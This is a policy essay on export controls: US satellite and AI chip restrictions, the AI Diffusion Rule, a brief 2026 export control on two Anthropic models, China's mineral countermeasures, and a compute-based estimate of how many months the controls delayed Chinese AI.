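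The concern was about China, but the stricter licensing applied to sales almost everywhere. An American manufacturer could need government approval to discuss technical details with a British or Canadian customer. European companies turned this into a selling point. The French-led manufacturer Alcatel offered a satellite that it advertised as free of parts covered by the American munitions rules, and China launched the first in 2005. (The company dropped the line in 2013, after American investigators found that some parts were covered after all.)

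By industry figures, the American share of the world's satellite-making revenue fell from about 63 per cent in the late 1990s to about 42 per cent in the mid-2000s. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, put the loss from export controls at about $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year. The world market was worth around $10 billion a year, so the association was attributing nearly the whole fall in market share to the controls. For 2003 to 2006, companies responding to a government survey reported losing only about $600 million a year in foreign sales because of the controls.

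The lower figure may miss customers who never asked an American company for a price, but the higher one leaves little room for other causes. The telecoms crash of the early 2000s cut demand for satellites, European manufacturers had merged into stronger companies with government support, and a few large orders could change each country's market share from year to year. American manufacturers would probably have lost some share anyway, and the controls made the loss worse.

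The controls kept Chinese rockets out of much of the commercial launch market, because they could no longer carry satellites with controlled American parts. But China learned to build communications satellites, and launched one for Nigeria in 2007. In 2012 the State and Defense departments concluded that most communications satellites could safely be removed from the munitions list. Congress allowed the change the following January, and it took effect in 2014, with exports to China still barred. The United States could probably have kept the restrictions on China throughout without making it so hard to sell satellites to its allies.

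### Why control lists grow

Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives three reasons why governments extend controls they first describe as narrow, one of which is that civilian and military industries use the same technology. In the late 1970s the Pentagon drew up a list of militarily critical technologies with fifteen broad headings, including software and computer networking, and Washington pressed CoCom to adopt wider controls. The Chinese government encourages civilian and military industries to share technology, which gives American officials a similar reason to restrict more companies. Congress has also debated cutting China off from all American chip technology, including technology for older chips, where the main worry was commercial.

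Governments also use controls in disputes that have little to do with the technology. President Carter restricted exports of oil equipment and computers after Moscow put the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky on trial, although CoCom permitted such sales. President Reagan imposed similar restrictions over Poland in the pipeline dispute of 1982. In 2019 the United States added SenseTime and other Chinese AI companies to the Entity List for their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Punishing the companies for this may have been justified, but it was a different aim from keeping China behind in AI.

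The third reason is domestic politics. An official who allows a sale may have to defend it in Congress if the product turns up in a weapon, but seldom has to answer for blocking a harmless one. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that, according to The Economist, anyone could buy in a thousand places. Senator Marco Rubio attacked the Biden administration's controls on China as "porous and ineffective". A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that he fought every day to limit the "yard" of controlled technologies, against pressure from the Defense Department and other agencies.

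The voting rules for the Entity List contribute to its growth. According to Crosignani and colleagues, a committee from four or five government departments can add a company by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove it, so a single department can keep a company on the list. Each addition also gives BIS's small staff more licence applications and inspections to handle.

Governments extend some controls because the original rule did not work. BIS brought the A800 and H800 under control in 2023 because Nvidia had designed them to fall just outside the limits. Governments can also relax controls. The United States raised its limits on computers a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002, and it relaxed the rule on the H200 in January 2026. Strong commercial pressure can shorten a list, especially when ordinary products have overtaken the controlled ones.

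### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious extension of the chip controls. It sorted countries into three tiers and would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exemptions for favoured buyers.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted purchases |
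| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland | National caps, with extra allowances for approved companies |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | Presumption of denial |

A Tier 2 country could ordinarily import chips with a total processing performance of up to 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer did not count towards this cap. Approved companies could import more if they met security standards. An approved American cloud company could build data centres in Tier 2 countries, but it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one Tier 2 country.

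The rule's caps would have limited how many chips a Chinese buyer could obtain through a reseller in Malaysia and how much computing power foreign data centres could rent out. Earlier controls had left both routes open. The Biden administration also wanted the largest AI data centres to stay in the United States and closely allied countries.

Governments in Tier 2 objected to being treated as a risk. Ten members of the European Union were in Tier 1 and seventeen were in Tier 2, although goods move freely between them. Poland, a NATO member, could buy fewer chips than Ireland, which is not in NATO. The European Commission argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Most Tier 2 countries were unlikely to reach the limit of 50,000 H100s soon, but an investor planning a large data centre had to consider what would happen if the host country did.

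Nvidia also objected, saying the rule would weaken American competitiveness, and Microsoft warned that Tier 2 countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. China could not then make enough AI chips for itself, so it could not replace Nvidia worldwide. But a government choosing a supplier for the next decade might prefer one that had never capped its purchases.

The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. President Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, on a tour of Gulf states that wanted hundreds of thousands of chips. The administration preferred to negotiate with governments one at a time. This avoided insulting many countries at once, but it left companies without a general rule to plan by.

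In its November 2026 rule, BIS restored some of the same restrictions for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, all formerly in Tier 2. Morrison Foerster report that the rule also restored earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries. The rule has no national caps and singles out countries where BIS sees a particular risk of diversion. It leaves Poland with no grounds for objection, though Brazil may have some.

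### Controlling a model instead of a chip

The AI Diffusion Rule would also have controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government never enforced that part, but in June 2026 it used export controls to restrict two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model. Fable was for general use and had stronger safeguards, while only selected customers could use Mythos. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

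Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls by letter on 12 June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence to provide the models to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export. The order therefore covered allies, foreign students and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not readily separate users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

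An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed to have found a way round a model's safeguards, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish its evidence. But if the company was right, the order denied foreigners very little that they could not get elsewhere.

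In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that a licence "is no longer required", and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that the company promised to let federal authorities test new frontier models before release.

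The order did not fit technology denial well, because it was not aimed at a rival and it cut off the country's own users. In practice, it mainly made an American company accept closer supervision. Earlier that month, the administration had issued an executive order on testing new models, but the testing was voluntary. Export law let the administration impose binding requirements immediately, by letter, for a purpose closer to domestic safety regulation.

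Controls on models also work differently from controls on chips. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every user within hours, whereas nobody can recall a chip from a foreign data centre. But if a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate because a copied model still needs hardware to run on.

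### China's restrictions on minerals

China has answered the chip controls with export controls of its own, mostly on minerals whose production it dominates. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its rules on lithography machines, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in specialised chips and optical equipment. It announced controls on graphite that October, three days after BIS updated the chip rules, and on antimony in August 2024. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

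China's strongest measure was a response to tariffs. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs on most countries, China required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The rule applied to exports to every country, and licences were slow to arrive. Ford stopped production at a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it was short of magnets.

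Washington was tightening its own controls at the same time. It barred the H20 in April and then restricted chip-design software. The two governments agreed in June that China would speed up mineral licences, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in early July. Nvidia announced in mid-July that it expected licences for the H20, and the US government issued the first in August. Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of the agreement on magnets.

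The H20 was as capable in August as it had been in April, so if it had been dangerous enough to ban, it was still dangerous after the mineral agreement. Otherwise, the ban had cost Nvidia billions of dollars for little security. Officials could reasonably reply that the H20 was one of the less important items under control and that the country needed the magnets, including for weapons. But the exchange also meant that Beijing had found a way to get a chip control lifted. Lind and Mastanduno argue that controls lose their military purpose when governments trade them like this.

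The next round was more explicitly about export controls. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies on the list. Ten days later Beijing announced its own version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. That November, each government suspended its new measure for a year, and China also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony.

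China's response to the remote-access rule of November 2026 was milder. On 17 November its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and an abuse of American jurisdiction (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Two days later Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

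On 24 November China extended the suspension of its mineral ban, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that exports to American military users remain banned, and quotes a Chinese trade researcher who called the extension a sign of goodwill. The extension also leaves Beijing free to restore the ban soon. The new expiry date falls eight days after public comments on the American rule close, although the announcement does not link the two.

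### When a restriction becomes overreach

Supporters of the controls accept that companies will lose money. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said "Such is life" to an audience that included chip executives who had complained about lost revenue. She said national security mattered more than short-term revenue. A government does not expect arms manufacturers to sell to its enemies, however profitable the orders.

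Supporters can also argue that lost revenue overstates the cost of the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that American chip companies earned money from China before 2018, but that the trade also let China develop some competitive capabilities. Some of those sales would eventually have created competitors, so a fair estimate of the cost would subtract the business that American companies would have lost to them anyway.

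This is a good defence of having controls, but it cannot justify every extension. A government could be right to withhold its best chips and still be wrong to require a licence for the next, weaker chip. The useful comparison is between what one more restriction denies and what it costs. Adding up the benefits and costs of the whole policy can hide an extension that does more harm than good.

Suppose a new rule would stop the sale of 100,000 chips a year to China. If Chinese companies would replace 70,000 of them with smuggled, rented or domestic chips, the rule denies China only 30,000. If the exporter can sell 80,000 of its chips elsewhere and loses a profit of $15,000 on each of the other 20,000, it loses $300 million, or $10,000 for each chip denied. If the rule also adds a 10 per cent chance of retaliation that would cost the economy $10 billion, the expected cost rises to $1.3 billion,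 or about $43,000 for each chip denied. If Chinese companies could replace 95,000 chips instead of 70,000, the expected cost would be $260,000 for each chip denied.

These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out enforcement and damage to alliances. It also doesn't measure the value of denying China a chip, which depends on what officials think China would do with it. But to do the calculation, officials would have to state their assumptions about replacement and retaliation, which are easy to ignore when a rule's supporters count only the sales it stops. In this example, the expected cost of retaliation is more than three times the exporter's lost profit, yet a study of company revenues would include it only if the retaliation happened.

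The same test can give different results for different parts of a single rule. Licensing satellite sales to China withheld launch business and know-how from the country Congress was worried about, while licensing sales to Britain added little except delay. A cap on chips for Poland would have denied China very little and annoyed an ally. Requiring licences for Malaysia will also annoy the country and reduce sales, but it has a much better chance of stopping chips that would otherwise reach China.

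## How much time the chip controls have bought

The time the controls have bought is China's present lag minus the lag there would have been without them. If the best Chinese AI model is seven months behind the best American one but would have been four months behind anyway, the controls bought three months. Researchers can measure only the present lag. Estimates of the Soviet lag in electronics had the same weakness.

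China was already behind when the controls were new. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Chinese companies could still legally buy A800s and H800s, but no Chinese developer had a model as good. A chip shortage cannot explain much of that early gap, but it should explain more of today's, because Chinese companies have since gone several years without Nvidia's best chips, apart from those they smuggled or rented.

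### Turning a chip shortage into months

Developers can improve a model by using more compute or more efficient algorithms, as Barnett (2025) explains. Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result with half the operations, a developer's effective compute doubles without any new chips.

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows g-fold a year and the target always has 1/k as much. The target reaches the leader's present level after L years, when its own growth has made up the factor k:

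g^L = k, so L = ln k ÷ ln g.

If the target has a fifth of the leader's effective compute, the lag is about 11 months when g is 6 and about 8 months when g is 10. Because the lag grows with the logarithm of the shortage k, each doubling of k adds the same amount of time, between four and five months when g is 6.

Both values of g are plausible. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. To measure progress in algorithms for *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 1.9-fold a year. Multiplying 1.9 by 3.3 gives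 a g of about 6. But these experiments covered only the first stage of training and left out whatever companies keep secret, so the leading companies' algorithms have probably improved faster. If they improve threefold a year, g is about 10.

Hardware growth may also be slowing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When growth is slower, the same shortage of computing power amounts to a longer delay.

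Measuring the lag in months can therefore be misleading. A lag of 8 months when g is 10 represents the same roughly fivefold gap in effective compute as a lag of 11 months when g is 6. If AI progress speeds up everywhere, the Chinese lag in months will shrink even if Chinese models are no closer in ability.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula gives a constant lag, so it fails if the target's compute grows more slowly than the leader's. Suppose the target again starts with a fifth of the leader's effective compute, but grows fourfold a year while the leader grows sixfold. At the start, the target needs about 14 months to reach the leader's current level. After two years, it has about an eleventh of the leader's effective compute and is about 21 months behind. The lag grows by about three and a half months a year, even without new restrictions.

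The formula also assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms, but some algorithms work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. If an algorithm multiplies the leader's efficiency by four and the target's by three, a fivefold gap in hardware becomes a 6.7-fold gap in effective compute. With g at 6, that adds about two months to the lag. Copying can shorten the lag by improving the target's algorithms without more hardware.

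Finally, k depends on who is being compared. The United States has far more compute than China, but several American companies divide it among themselves. If the largest American developer used a seventh of American AI compute, China could roughly match that company by pooling all of its own. But China's chips vary in type and are spread across many places, so they would be hard to use together.

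### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, so its average chip is much weaker.

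These shares are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats separate data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because the data cover only verified systems and little is known about the rest. National shares also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. One reason for the difference is that, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the companies building the most advanced models do not use most of the world's AI compute.

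| Comparison | k | Lag if g is 6 | Lag if g is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories (Parrack) | 3.5 | 8 months | 7 months |
| Countries (Epoch AI) | 7.2 | 13 months | 10 months |
| Countries (Parrack) | 9 | 15 months | 11 months |

The gap between American and Chinese models is closest to the figures for laboratories. In January 2026 Epoch AI compared when each country's models reached the same score on its combined index of tests. Since 2023 the Chinese models had been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. In November the writer Dan Wang put the gap at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

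This agreement doesn't prove the formula right, because two different explanations would produce a gap of about seven months. The lag may depend on a laboratory's compute, or the national ratio may matter more and copying may have shortened the lag by several months.

### A rough estimate of the time bought

Estimating what the controls contributed requires a guess at how much compute China would have had without them. In the year before they began, Nvidia earned 26 per cent of its revenue in China. Suppose China would otherwise have had a quarter of the world's AI compute and the United States 60 per cent. The national ratio would then be 2.4 instead of 7.2, so the controls tripled it. The time bought is ln 3 ÷ ln g years, which is about seven months if g is 6 and just under six months if g is 10.

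That is probably too high. American spending on AI chips grew enormously after ChatGPT, and Chinese companies might not have kept up even with unrestricted access to chips. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The chip shortage partly explains this gap too, since it limits how many paying customers the Chinese firms can serve. If the ratio would have been 5 without the controls, the controls bought only about two months.

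An estimate of two to seven months seems reasonable, though it depends heavily on these guesses. Leakage has shortened the delay. If smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, stopping all of them would have added another two or three months.

### Training, experiments and serving users

The controls probably limit the final training of a model less than they limit other uses of compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Several large Chinese internet companies each have about 10,000 H200s, enough to do 3 × 10^25 operations in about three months at the 40 per cent of peak speed assumed earlier.

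A Chinese company would also need methods as efficient as Anthropic's, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for attempts to slow the spread of AI by controlling compute. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest may have used more compute.

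Most Chinese companies still cannot carry out the largest training runs. Our World in Data reports an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The same 10,000 H200s would take more than seven years to perform that many. Very large runs also need many chips in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

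Chip controls hamper experiments more. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to the recent growth in models' abilities, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers find better algorithms largely by trying them out, and most of what they try does not work. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress to algorithms and counts compute for experiments among the sources of better algorithms. Chip controls therefore slow some algorithmic progress too.

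Research speed grows more slowly than compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack suggests that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute might do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of the ratio. A Chinese laboratory can offset some of that disadvantage by reading what others publish.

Serving users takes compute away from experiments. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American companies were putting huge amounts of compute into next-generation research. He said his own team was stretched thin and used most of its resources to deliver existing products. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. Complaining about chips may help Chinese developers get more help from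 Beijing, but it is harder to see what Lin would gain from giving his own industry such poor odds.

The lag is longest in the number of people, or AI agents, that a country can serve. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that global compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold because software also improved. If China grows at these rates from a national ratio of 7.2, it will take about two years to match present American compute and about 15 months to match the present American capacity to run agents. This is why Parrack can describe the American lead as a few months in research but several years in compute.

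The difference could matter a great deal if AI agents do much of a country's work, because two countries with equally good models could still differ greatly in how much they can do with them. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States then has 17 times as much left for everything else.

### Copying and open weights

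A developer can narrow the gap through distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a better one. The better model's owner has already done the research and much of the trial and error, so the copier needs fewer chips for the same result. If distillation halved the effective compute a Chinese developer needed, it would cut the lag by about four and a half months with g at 6, nearly as much as the controls may have added.

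In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but its figures are specific. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be about 32 billion tokens. That is enough to teach a model better ways of reasoning or writing code, but not to replace the first stage of training, for which developers of large models usually use many trillions of tokens.

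Distillation also cannot make a copy better than the original model, and it can begin only once the copier has access to that model. If American companies use their best models privately for several months before releasing them, the copier's lag can grow by that much without any change in the supply of chips. A rival that stole a model's weights would not have to wait for the release. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can steal weights or copy algorithmic secrets, and argues that the leading laboratories are not on track to protect themselves from a foreign government.

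Chinese developers also help one another by publishing weights. When a company with enough chips trains a strong model and releases it, others can start from it instead of spending compute repeating the work. Jin and colleagues find that the best modified versions of open models repeatedly match or beat the official releases of the same size, although the advantage shrinks for larger models. They also cite a finding that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed from 8 to 1.7 per cent on some tests. That comparison includes American open models, which Chinese developers also use.

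Copying and open weights shorten the lag in ability but do little about the shortage of chips for serving users.

### Whether a few months are worth having

Some supporters of the controls think months matter because AI now helps to build AI. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. AP based its report on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, which tests the abilities of AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data.

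Suppose the leader gets AI tools that double its research speed seven months before the target does. In those seven months it makes progress that would have taken fourteen months at the old rate. When the target gets similar tools, it is still seven months behind, but that gap now represents twice as much progress. A short lead could therefore become more valuable without getting longer.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for this that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written under a pseudonym, questions whether AI tools caused the acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from training models to reason, a year later. If so, the doubling happens only once and doesn't make a short lead more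 valuable.

Others value a lead because it leaves room for caution. Parrack argues that the United States can run AI research below full speed while it works on safety and security. Parrack says failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A single bad accident could therefore lose as much time as the controls have gained, and a developer with a lead has time to avoid some accidents by going more slowly. But this benefit depends on developers using the lead to be careful, and companies that compete with one another as well as with China may not.

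*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) is more sceptical of technological leads. It argues that countries should not give up lasting safety rules for an advantage that vanishes in months, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. That fall looks less decisive now, since Chinese models were still months behind in late 2026. The paper also argues against deregulation, not chip controls, so a government could accept its argument and still want the controls, as long as it did not use them as a reason to race.

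The main objection to the controls is that they delay China briefly but create a lasting competitor. Lewis expects them to produce "a stronger Chinese AI and chip industry", and thinks any harm to an opponent's programmes will be too small to make up for it. This effect also has to be measured against what would have happened without the controls. Beijing was already funding a domestic chip industry, so the controls are responsible only for how much sooner it arrives or how much larger it grows. If they bring Chinese independence in chips forward from 2040 to 2035, the United States gains a lead of a few months in the years before 2035 but loses five years of sales and influence.

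Whether that is a good trade depends mostly on how important those years are. If AI develops gradually, like most technologies, a competitive Chinese chip industry will matter much more by 2035 than a delay of a few months. If AI becomes able to do most AI research in the next few years, those months could be worth far more than the sales. On present evidence, the second possibility is serious enough to give the delay some value, but not enough to justify it regardless of the drawbacks.

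The case for the controls would be stronger if American models pulled further ahead in ability as they took over more research, while Chinese laboratories with similar methods but fewer chips failed to keep up. It would also be stronger if an American company used its lead to fix a dangerous flaw before a Chinese model reached the same ability. If several companies had that chance and all of them rushed ahead instead, the argument that a lead gives companies time to be careful would look much weaker.

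The best evidence for the critics would be Chinese chips selling well in countries where buyers could have chosen Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could be producing only around 1 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. If Huawei is instead producing 10 per cent as much by then, the controls will have failed to hold back the industry they were also encouraging. The critics' case would also be stronger if Chinese models stayed about seven months behind while China's share of compute kept falling, since the formula predicts a growing lag. However, one would have to know how much of the Chinese progress came from copying American models before concluding that chips matter less than expected.
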